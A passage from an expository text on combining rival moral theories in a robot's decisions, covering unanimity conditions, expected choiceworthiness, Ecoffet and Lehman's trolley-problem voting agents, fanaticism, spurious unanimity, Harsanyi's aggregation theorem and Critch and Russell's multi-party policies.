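If the rule must also treat all theories alike, every theory has a veto. Weymark proves that adding the strong unanimity condition then leaves exactly one rule, under which a is at least as good as b only when every theory ranks a at least as high as b. A Pareto-based agent follows this rule, so its defenders can argue that no other rule meets these conditions. A rule that ranks more pairs of options would have to violate at least one of them.

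Equal treatment is easier to give up for theories than for people, because voters can complain if their votes count for less, but nobody is wronged when a theory that almost no one believes has little influence. But giving it up only shrinks the group of theories with vetoes. Independence matters more, because it prevents a rule from using a third option to judge how strongly a theory favours a over b. Weymark notes that knowing the size of differences within each theory doesn't help if those differences can't be compared between theories.

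Relaxing transitivity doesn't remove the vetoes either. Blair and Pollak (1982) examine rules that only have to avoid circular rankings. When there are more options than voters, at least one voter can veto some pairwise decisions, and the share of pairs that some voter can veto approaches 100% as the number of options grows.

### Methods that respect agreement

Researchers on moral uncertainty have proposed several more decisive methods. The standard one, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, ranks options by a weighted sum of the theories' scores, using the credence in each theory as its weight. If every credence is positive and stays the same for all options, this method satisfies both unanimity conditions, for the same reason that positive linear weights never select a dominated policy. Unlike unanimity, it requires a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues defend it for theories whose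 scores can be compared.

Another method is to follow the theory with the highest credence. It satisfies the weak condition, since that theory is among those that agree, but it fails the strong one. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a theory with 60% credence permits two acts and a theory with 40% credence forbids the second. The method therefore allows either act, although choosing the first avoids any risk of wrongdoing. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman fix this by using the next most credible theory to break ties.

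Their version satisfies the strong condition but can still give strange results. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ slightly in how much extra weight they give to benefits for the worse off. All 98 recommend the same act, but the rule follows utilitarianism instead.

When moral theories only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, a voting method that awards points by rank and weights them by credence in each theory. If every theory ranks one option above another, that option gets more points from each, so the rule satisfies unanimity. But it violates independence, because adding an option can change how many points separate two others.

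Respecting unanimity is a modest achievement because it doesn't resolve the cases that motivate these methods. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a decision-maker is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two acts are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. A third act is slightly wrong on both. MacAskill and colleagues consider the third act the sensible hedge, and many people would agree. Requiring unanimity doesn't select it, since each of the other acts ranks above it on one of the views.

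### The trolley experiments

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turned these ideas into learning algorithms. They trained agents in four small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to hit people on a track. The number of people, X, varied from 1 to 10. Depending on the version, the agent could do nothing, divert the trolley towards someone else, or push a large man in front of it, sometimes after lying to a guard. Utilitarianism counted everyone who was harmed, while the deontological theory counted only harm that the agent caused. One version had these scores:

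| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

When X is above 2, the theories disagree about every pair of actions, so requiring unanimity rules out none of the three actions. Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory to have influence in proportion to its credence, regardless of the scale of its scores, and they tested two ways to do this.

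In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. Each program gets the same budget per episode for voting for or against actions. The algorithm multiplies each vote by the credence in that program's theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns the votes that best serve its theory, given how the others vote.

This voting method had two flaws. When the agent had to choose between diverting the trolley towards one person and doing nothing, the theory with the higher credence won whether X was 2 or 10. Both programs used their whole voting budgets on the only decision, so a theory with more at stake had no more influence. When each episode contained two trolley problems, the programs sometimes saved votes for the second, and the stakes began to matter. The other flaw appeared in the version with three actions, where the agent either pushed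 the man or did nothing and almost never diverted the trolley, the obvious compromise. It sometimes compromised when the programs had trained without information about which theory they would face.

Variance voting doesn't let the programs vote strategically. It divides each theory's scores by their typical spread across the available actions, multiplies the results by the credences, and adds them up:

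Score of a = C₁Q₁(a)/σ₁ + C₂Q₂(a)/σ₂ + …

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, Qᵢ(a) is the expected total under that theory from action a and what follows it, and σᵢ is the spread. In a simplified version with one decision per episode and X distributed evenly between 1 and 10, the compromise wins at X = 10 whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between about 14% and 80%. The trained agents also compromised when the credences were similar.

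Ecoffet and Lehman prove that variance voting respects unanimity once training has settled, because the spreads σᵢ are then fixed and the method adds up the theories' scores with positive weights Cᵢ/σᵢ. They also note that learning with fixed spreads is equivalent to training on a single reward with those weights. The agent therefore uses an ordinary linear scalarization, even though the theories have no common scale.

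The weights depend on which actions are available, so variance voting violates independence. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the choice between diverting the trolley towards one person and doing nothing. It scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, and the agent never chose it. But it increased the spread of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological ones, so utilitarianism lost influence over the choice between the other two actions. In the simplified version with X = 10, diverting the trolley normally requires a credence in utilitarianism of about 37%, but about 78% with the doomsday action. The designer could delete the doomsday action because both theories rank it last, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this remedy works in more complex cases.

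They also considered following a theory picked at random, with probabilities equal to the credences. In their example, two theories give three actions scores of (0, 100), (99, 99) and (100, 0). Random choice never selects the second action, because neither theory ranks it first. With equal credences, the lottery's expected score is 50 on each theory, compared with 99 for the second action. Before the draw, the lottery violates unanimity because both theories prefer the second action to it, even though the action it selects is always best on one theory. Repeating the lottery is also dangerous. If a theory with 0.1% credence favours a catastrophe and the agent draws a theory at every step, the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 steps is about 63%.

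Ecoffet and Lehman conjectured, without proof, that Nash voting satisfies independence but violates unanimity. A small example shows how a violation can arise. Suppose three theories with equal credence all rank a above b, but their programs all spend their budgets on b. Then b wins, and no program can change the result by itself, so this is a Nash equilibrium, the kind of stable outcome the method is meant to reach. Training may well avoid it, since voting for a can never hurt a program in this example and might help, but the equilibrium itself doesn't guarantee unanimity.

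Later work has focused on low-credence theories that dominate decisions because their scores are extreme. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has to choose between two rooms. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism, under which the left room scores −1 and the right room −2, and 1% credence in deontology, under which they score −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right because of a theory in which it has only 1% credence. If a verdict required all the theories to agree, deontology could prevent the robot from reaching one but could not determine the choice by itself.

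Szabo and colleagues propose averaging the scores after trimming the extremes, or choosing the option with the highest median score, weighted by credence. They prove that the median rule is never fanatical in this sense. It satisfies the weak unanimity condition but fails the strong one, because the insensitivity to extreme scores that prevents fanaticism also makes it miss some improvements. For example, if three theories have equal credence, options scoring (0, 5, 10) and (0, 5, 20) tie, although the second is better on one theory and worse on none.

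### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Even unanimous agreement may do little to justify a choice if the reasons behind it conflict. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity and imagines a proposal for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer neighbour. One group supports the bridge because it expects the bridge to end the traditional way of life, which it wants. Another group values those traditions and expects little extra traffic, so it sees the bridge as a convenience that won't endanger them. Everyone wants the bridge, but each group would oppose it if it accepted the other's prediction. Mongin argues that their agreement therefore gives an outside observer no reason to favour building it.

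In *Agents in Discord*, Metschl gives a numerical example adapted from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Alice and Bob must choose between x and y, whose results depend on which of two states the world is in.

| | Alice | Bob | Average of their inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first state | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Utility of x in each state | 10, 3 | 2, 9 | 6, 6 |
| Utility of y in each state | 1, 6 | 9, 2 | 5, 4 |
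| Expected utility of x | 4.4 | 4.1 | 6 |
| Expected utility of y | 5 | 6.9 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y, but an observer who averages their probabilities and their utilities prefers x. Metschl describes a stricter condition from Isaac Levi, which counts only preferences that each person would still hold after adopting the other's probabilities. Their shared preference for y fails this test, because Alice would score x at 7.9 and y at 2.5 with Bob's probabilities, and Bob would score them at 7.6 and 3.4 with Alice's.

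Mongin considers a similar repair, which counts unanimity only when people agree on both the probabilities and the values, but finds that even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn with very few white balls, and neither sees the other's ball. Each says the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer can infer that each drew a white ball, since otherwise they would have expected a total of zero, which is even. The total is therefore two, and the unanimous judgment is wrong.

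A robot can avoid these problems by using one set of predictions for all its moral theories. But if separate evaluators each make their own predictions and report only a final ranking, the robot can't tell whether their agreement is spurious without also having their predictions and values.

Spurious unanimity can also occur when everyone agrees on the facts. In another version of Mongin's example, the bridge is certain to destroy the traditional way of life and to make life easier for the poor. Cynics welcome the first effect and regret the second, while sentimentalists do the opposite. With invented numbers, the cynics might score the effects +3 and −1, and the sentimentalists −1 and +3, so both groups give the bridge a total of +2. But someone who shared both groups' regrets and neither group's enthusiasm would give it −2.

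This objection is serious if the scores represent people whose opinions the robot is supposed to combine, but weaker if they represent theories, one of which is correct. If either the cynics' or the sentimentalists' theory must be true, the bridge is the better choice even though their reasons differ. But the designer has to be confident that the list includes the correct theory. If the correct theory is a third one that shares only the two groups' regrets, their agreement is no evidence in favour of the bridge.

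### Credences that vary by action

Szabo and Modgil (2025) challenge unanimity in another way in *Accounting for Context*. They argue that a robot should trust a theory less where the theory is hard to apply. For example, utilitarian predictions may be unreliable when a robot has little time or computing power, while a simple rule may still work. Since a theory can be harder to apply to some actions than to others, they let the credence in it vary by action.

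Suppose two theories give option a the scores (5, 1) and option b the scores (6, 2). Both rank b higher by one point. If the credences are 0.9 and 0.1 for a, but 0.1 and 0.9 for b, the expected scores are

a: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

b: 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4

The robot chooses a, which is worse on both theories. With any fixed credences, b would win by exactly one point.

Szabo and Modgil give the example of a robot in a burning hospital during a military blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin and the right room an unconscious patient. Ordinary utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. A second theory, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences, scores them 4 and 3. The robot's initial credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the second theory. The robot has too little computing power for reliable utilitarian calculations,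 but the second theory has a simple rule about saving lives that covers the right room. The credences for the right room are therefore adjusted to about 0.13 and 0.87, while those for the left room stay the same. The left room then scores 2.2 and the right room 2.61, so the robot goes right although both theories score the left room higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can contradict the theories' agreement in this way if the context can shift the credences for each action freely.

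Szabo and Modgil conclude that this violation reveals the limits of methods that ignore context, and they don't consider it a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They give the example of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women had higher admission rates than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to departments and the credences to the shares of applicants.

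One reply is that a credence is a degree of belief that a theory is correct, and a theory can't be correct for one room and incorrect for the other. The shares of applicants at Berkeley differed between men and women, but the robot compares two actions under the same uncertainty about morality. Szabo and Modgil can answer that their credences measure how appropriate it is to rely on a theory in a given context. But that would make them measures of reliability, and there are better ways to account for reliability.

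If the calculations about the insulin are unreliable, the robot can correct the scores that depend on them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the blockade will end soon and saving the insulin will be worth nothing. The left room's scores then fall from 1 and 4 to 0.5 and 2. With the original credences, the left room scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1 overall, and the right room scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The robot still goes right, but that room now scores higher on the second theory, 3 to 2, so the choice no longer violates unanimity. Szabo and Modgil's adjustment doesn't lower the left room's score, because both theories are equally unreliable there and making the credences add up to 1 cancels the reduction.

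Credences that vary by action also make the result depend on where each theory's scale starts. In the example with a and b, adding 3 to both of the second theory's scores leaves its ranking and the one-point difference unchanged, so it could not affect the choice if the credences were fixed. But with credences that vary, a scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9 and b scores 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1, so the robot switches to b. A designer who uses such credences therefore has to find a common zero for the theories as well as a common unit.

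## How agreement plus expected utility leads back to a weighted sum

Agreement among moral theories leaves most hard choices open, but it constrains an agent much more if the agent also treats risk in the standard way. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), John Harsanyi considered people whose individual rankings, along with the overall ranking, follow the usual rules for choices under risk. He showed that if the overall ranking also respects unanimity, it must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025) that Mill and Sidgwick had argued for utilitarianism but took its summing of well-being for granted. The same mathematics applies when moral theories replace people, so a designer who accepts these modest-looking conditions ends up with a weighted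 sum of the theories' utilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The rules for choices under risk come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory. They apply to lotteries, which are options whose results depend on chance with known probabilities. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
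- Independence: if A is better than B, then replacing B with A in a larger lottery makes that lottery better. If A and B are equally good, the replacement makes no difference.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a mix of A and C is better than B when the chance of C is small enough, and worse than B when the chance of A is small enough.

If a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms, there is a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and the ranking orders lotteries by expected utility. The function's zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale.

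Suppose one moral theory values only the patient's compliance, another values only autonomy, and both rank lotteries by average score. The care robot's return vectors then also list its scores under the two theories. Let t₁ and t₂ be the theories' utilities and U the overall utility. Harsanyi's unanimity condition requires the overall ranking to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever both theories are. Lotteries with the same t₁ and t₂ must therefore have the same U, so U depends only on t₁ and t₂.

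All three utilities are also averages over a lottery's possible results. Suppose the robot insists with probability 9/22, persuades with probability 8/22 and lectures with probability 5/22. Its average scores are (8, 3), the same as Warn's, so

U(Warn) = (9 × U(Insist) + 8 × U(Persuade) + 5 × U(Lecture))/22

If Insist and Lecture each have an overall utility of 10 and Persuade has 21, Warn must have 14. All of these numbers fit one formula, compliance plus twice autonomy, which also gives Leave 20. The same reasoning works for any mix. On a graph of U against the two scores, the points must lie on a flat surface, so

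U = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + a constant

Strong unanimity makes both weights positive, because raising one theory's score without lowering the other's must raise U. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, separate the two steps. Agreement about ties is enough to produce a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights, and agreement about preferences rules out the negative weights. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) report that Harsanyi's initial proof was faulty, but they and others have since proved the theorem.

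### Riedener's version for moral uncertainty

Stefan Riedener's *Uncertain Values* (2021) adapts the argument to an agent that doesn't know which moral theory is true. The book considers theories about which outcomes are better, and Riedener has doubts about extending the approach to theories of duty. The options are lotteries over pairs of a theory and an outcome. One lottery might give a 50% chance that only compliance matters and the robot insists, and a 50% chance that only autonomy matters and the robot leaves. No ordinary robot can make its action depend on which moral theory is true. Riedener replies that a demon who knew the true theory could build a button whose effect depends on it, so it makes sense to ask how good pressing the button would be.

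Riedener assumes that each theory satisfies the four axioms, that the overall ranking does too, and that it respects unanimity between options with the same probabilities for the theories. It follows that the overall value of an option A is

p₁g₁(A) + p₂g₂(A) + …

where pᵢ is the probability that theory i is true and gᵢ(A) is the expected value of A under that theory. This is the method of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. The theorem supports it without relying on intuitions about particular cases.

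Riedener defends the premises one at a time. Transitivity follows from the meaning of "better", since all comparatives are transitive. Independence captures the compelling thought that improving one part of a lottery and changing nothing else improves the whole. Continuity is plausible at least for finite worlds, because nothing in them seems infinitely better than anything else. Riedener finds unanimity very plausible for theories, even if it is doubtful for people, and regards completeness as the weakest premise.

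### What a nonlinear rule gives up

If the premises imply a weighted sum, any nonlinear rule must violate at least one of them. Maximin can violate different premises depending on when the robot applies it. The table compares two versions of maximin with an equally weighted sum, and includes an invented option that scores (2, 2) with certainty.

| Rule | Insist | Leave | Coin toss between them | Certain (2, 2) |
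|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the average scores | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Lower of the two average scores | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Average of each result's lower score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Maximin under SER, which scores an option by the lower of its two averages, violates independence. Insist and Leave both score zero, so under independence, replacing Leave with Insist in a coin toss between them should make no difference. But the replacement makes insisting certain, which lowers the score from 5 to 0.

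Once the coin has landed, the robot has a reason to toss it again. If the result is Insist, that option scores 0 and another toss scores 5. The same reasoning applies after every result, so the robot would never treat the patient. It can stop by committing itself to the first result, but it then has to follow a policy that its own rule ranks below another toss. Other rules that reward a balance between averages have the same problem. One of Riedener's examples adds the square roots of the theories' expected scores. With equal credences, omitted here because they don't affect the ranking, it gives Insist about 3.2 and the coin toss about 4.5.

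Under ESR, maximin ranks options by the average of each result's lower score. It satisfies all four axioms because it maximizes the expectation of a single number. But it ranks the certain (2, 2) above the coin toss, even though the toss has an expected score of 5 under both theories. Over a thousand such choices, the robot would give up about 3,000 points under each theory.

### Leaving some options unranked

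Completeness is the assumption that defenders of Pareto fronts can most naturally reject. Riedener accepts that a single theory's ranking can have gaps, and adds that comparisons between theories can have them too. If one theory values only beauty and another only welfare, there may be no exact amount of beauty that matters as much under the first as a given amount of welfare does under the second. Riedener therefore also develops a version of the argument that does not assume completeness.

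A Pareto-based agent that compares average scores has a ranking that is incomplete but satisfies transitivity, independence and unanimity. Harsanyi's theorem therefore doesn't show that the ranking is inconsistent. Critics need other arguments, such as those about exploitation and waste over repeated choices.

### Fairness and independence

Suppose a hospital has one dose of medicine and two patients, Ana and Ben, with equal claims to it. Giving it to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben, so independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than picking Ana. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives Ben a chance. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces this criticism through Sen's work to Harsanyi's 1975 response. Harsanyi held that society should be at least as rational as its members and should therefore satisfy independence. Ma and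 Safra, in *Fairness and utilitarianism without independence*, reply that principles for social decisions should not come from how individuals behave.

Defenders of independence can describe the outcomes in more detail, distinguishing going without medicine after a fair toss from going without because a doctor picked someone else. The coin toss then no longer leads to the same outcomes as picking Ana or Ben directly, and preferring it doesn't violate independence. Riedener finds this strategy convincing for standard theories of value. But a designer could defend the maximin robot the same way, by claiming that insisting is better when a coin has selected it. Unless someone decides which differences between outcomes are morally relevant, independence rules out very little.

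Diamond's objection is also stronger for people than for theories, because Ben has a complaint if he never had a chance of getting the medicine, whereas a theory isn't owed a chance to decide what is done.

Giving up independence may not be enough to avoid expected utility. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives expected utility for society from statewise dominance and other axioms. Statewise dominance, which is harder to reject than independence, means roughly that an option is better if its outcome is better however the uncertainty turns out. But the proof depends on comparing populations of different sizes, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a fixed list of moral theories.

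### Absolute prohibitions

Suppose a theory forbids the robot to kill a patient, whatever the benefits. Making a patient slightly more comfortable is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than killing the patient. Continuity then implies that some risk of killing the patient is small enough to accept for the sake of comfort, but someone who believes in the absolute prohibition will reject any such risk.

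Almost everything a robot does carries some risk, so strict priority again leaves comfort, the second objective, with almost no influence. The designer could program the robot to ignore any risk below one in 10,000. But if it takes a risk of one in 20,000 on each of 100,000 visits, it will kill five patients on average. Riedener's view that betterness is a matter of degree is unlikely to persuade someone who believes in the prohibition, because that is the point in dispute. The practical problem is a stronger objection because it applies even if the prohibition is correct.

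A rule can also violate continuity without containing any prohibition. Riedener's *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020) considers a rule that follows the theory with the highest credence and uses the others to break ties. Suppose one theory, with a credence of 2/3, ranks A and B equally and both above C, while the other ranks A above B and ranks B and C equally. The rule then ranks A above B and B above C. But any mix of A and C, however small the chance of C, is worse than B under the leading theory and so ranks below B overall. The leading theory has absolute priority, just as the first objective does under a lexicographic rule.

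### Theories that don't supply expected utilities

A moral theory might rank outcomes but not lotteries, or it might violate one of the four axioms. Riedener accepts that the theorem covers only theories that satisfy all four.

Sen also objected that Harsanyi's utility functions describe how people rank lotteries, so they might not measure how well off people are. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) explain that he accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism in the proper sense. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), Greaves replies that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity. On this view, Harsanyi chose a reasonable way to make the idea exact, and the dispute is mainly about words.

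The distinction can affect what a robot does. Dietrich and Jabarian (2019), in *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, show that "expected value" is ambiguous when theories are averse to risk. In their example, an agent has equal credence in two theories, both of which value an even chance of 4 or 0 at only 1. One option has a guaranteed outcome, worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. The other is a coin toss between an outcome both theories value at 4 and one both value at 0. Each option gives the agent an even chance of 4 or 0, but the uncertainty is moral in the first case and factual in the second.

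| Method | Disputed outcome | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1 |
| Ex post | 2 | 2 |
| Ex ante | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | 1 | 2 |

The standard method averages the values that the theories assign to the option, so it lowers the score only for factual risk. The ex post method averages the values of the final outcomes, without accounting for the theories' aversion to risk. The ex ante method uses each theory's valuation of the agent's overall chances of 4 or 0, including those that come from moral uncertainty, so it lowers both scores. The reverse method lowers the score only for moral risk.

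Whether the agent respects unanimity can depend on the method. Suppose the agent could instead have an outcome that both theories value at 1.5. Both theories rank this above the coin toss, which they value at 1. But the ex post and reverse methods rank the coin toss higher because they score it at 2. The standard method always respects unanimity, but its overall ranking can violate independence because the theories' own rankings do.

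Dietrich and Jabarian prove that the four methods they consider all agree if and only if the agent is certain that every theory's value for a lottery is the average value of its outcomes. An agent with any doubt about this also has to choose a method. But denying that theories supply expected utilities doesn't by itself remove the weights, because all four methods still use credences to average the theories' scores.

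### Limiting unanimity to certain outcomes

A designer could require the robot to respect agreement only when the results are certain. The robot could then maximize the average of any function that rises with both theories' scores. For example, it could value each result by the lower of the two theories' scores, which would lead it to choose the certain (2, 2) even though both theories prefer the coin toss.

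There is a good argument for this when the scores belong to people. Riedener discusses an example by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve in which two people can either have 20 units of good each for certain or face a lottery that gives one of them 31 and the other 10, with equal chances. Each person expects 20.5 from the lottery, so unanimity favours it. But an egalitarian who thinks 20 each is better than 31 and 10 can reject the lottery before the draw, because the result will be unequal whoever wins.

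Riedener sees no similar reason to want equality between theories. Only the true theory's score measures how good the result is. If only compliance matters, the coin toss between Insist and Leave has an expected value of 5, while the certain (2, 2) has a value of 2. The values are the same if only autonomy matters. A robot that chooses (2, 2) therefore does worse in expectation whichever theory is correct.

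The same caution can lead to strange results even without moral uncertainty. Suppose the agent is certain of one theory, which ranks options by expected value, but maximizes the average square root of that theory's values. It prefers a guaranteed 20, with a square root of about 4.47, to an even chance of 10 or 31, with an average square root of about 4.37. But the theory ranks the gamble higher, because its expected value is 20.5.

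The case for limiting unanimity is stronger when the scores measure two values that a patient needs together, like effectiveness and comfort in Röpke's treatment example. Both values contribute to the same good result, whereas rival theories differ on what a good result is.

An intermediate option is to keep some unanimity under risk. Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, applies it to only two kinds of comparison. In the first, both options give everyone the same result as everyone else, whatever happens. In the second, the two options always lead to the same set of individual results, though different people may receive them. This leaves room for concern about inequality. Bradley also assumes impartiality between people and that an option is at least as good overall if its result is at least as good in every possible case. These premises don't imply a weighted sum,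 but they imply a condition similar to independence and prevent an evaluator from using different attitudes to risk for different people. However, impartiality allows two people to swap results without changing the overall value, and a designer with 90% credence in one theory and 10% in another would not let the theories swap scores.

### Where the weights come from

If a designer accepts all the premises, the theorem guarantees that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. Weights that make the robot insist and weights that make it leave both satisfy every condition. The theorem also doesn't establish how to compare the theories' units.

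Even a complete overall ranking may not determine the weights. If the robot can only insist, leave or mix the two, its compliance and autonomy scores always add up to 10, so weights of 3 on compliance and 1 on autonomy produce the same ranking as weights of 4 and 2. Coulhon and Mongin examine affine independence, the condition that rules out such cases.

Harsanyi could appeal to impartiality and give everyone equal weight. The corresponding numbers for theories are credences, but a credence doesn't measure how much is at stake under a theory. Riedener proposes defining the stakes by the overall ranking. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and gaining one point of autonomy makes up for losing two points of compliance in that ranking. Then, by definition, a point of autonomy is worth twice as much under the autonomy theory as a point of compliance is under the compliance theory.

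Andrew Sepielli has objected that this definition assumes expected value is the right standard. Riedener replies that it assumes much less, because the axioms and unanimity already imply a weighted sum, and the definition only rules out saying that one theory has extra influence beyond its probability and its stakes. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't help a committee that has no overall ranking yet. The committee can't use the definition to discover how much autonomy makes up for a loss of compliance, because it must already know this to apply the definition.

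### When the parties make different predictions

Harsanyi's theorem gives each party a fixed weight, but it assumes that all parties make the same factual predictions. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an agent that acts for several parties who disagree about the facts. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green.

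If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can't follow this policy. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it splits the cake whatever the colour. If her weight is lower, Bob gets the whole cake, and if it is higher, Alice does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of the choices tie, but no way of breaking the tie gives both Alice and Bob an expected utility of 27.

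Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that this party gave to the robot's observations so far:

current weight ∝ starting weight × probability the party gave to the observations

If the starting weights are equal, observing a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob. If Alice made three such predictions about independent events and all came true, the ratio would be 729 to 1. If the parties share the same beliefs, each observation multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

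An efficient policy still requires weights. Evaluated at the start, it maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own predictions. The weights shift only when the robot reconsiders its choice after an observation.

Alice and Bob's agreement is also spurious unanimity, since they accept the bet only because they disagree about the colour. Anyone with a single estimate of the colour would expect a total utility of 30 from the bet and 40 from splitting the cake. The loser may want to cancel the agreement once the cake is visible, and Critch and Russell note that such contracts depend on the parties staying willing to honour them.

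They hope that efficient policies will make countries or companies more willing to share an AI system instead of racing to build their own. But a shared system that follows such a policy gives more and more weight to the party that predicts best. If a hospital's doctors forecast patients' reactions better than its nurses do, the robot will increasingly favour the doctors' values, although forecasting well doesn't show that their values are better.
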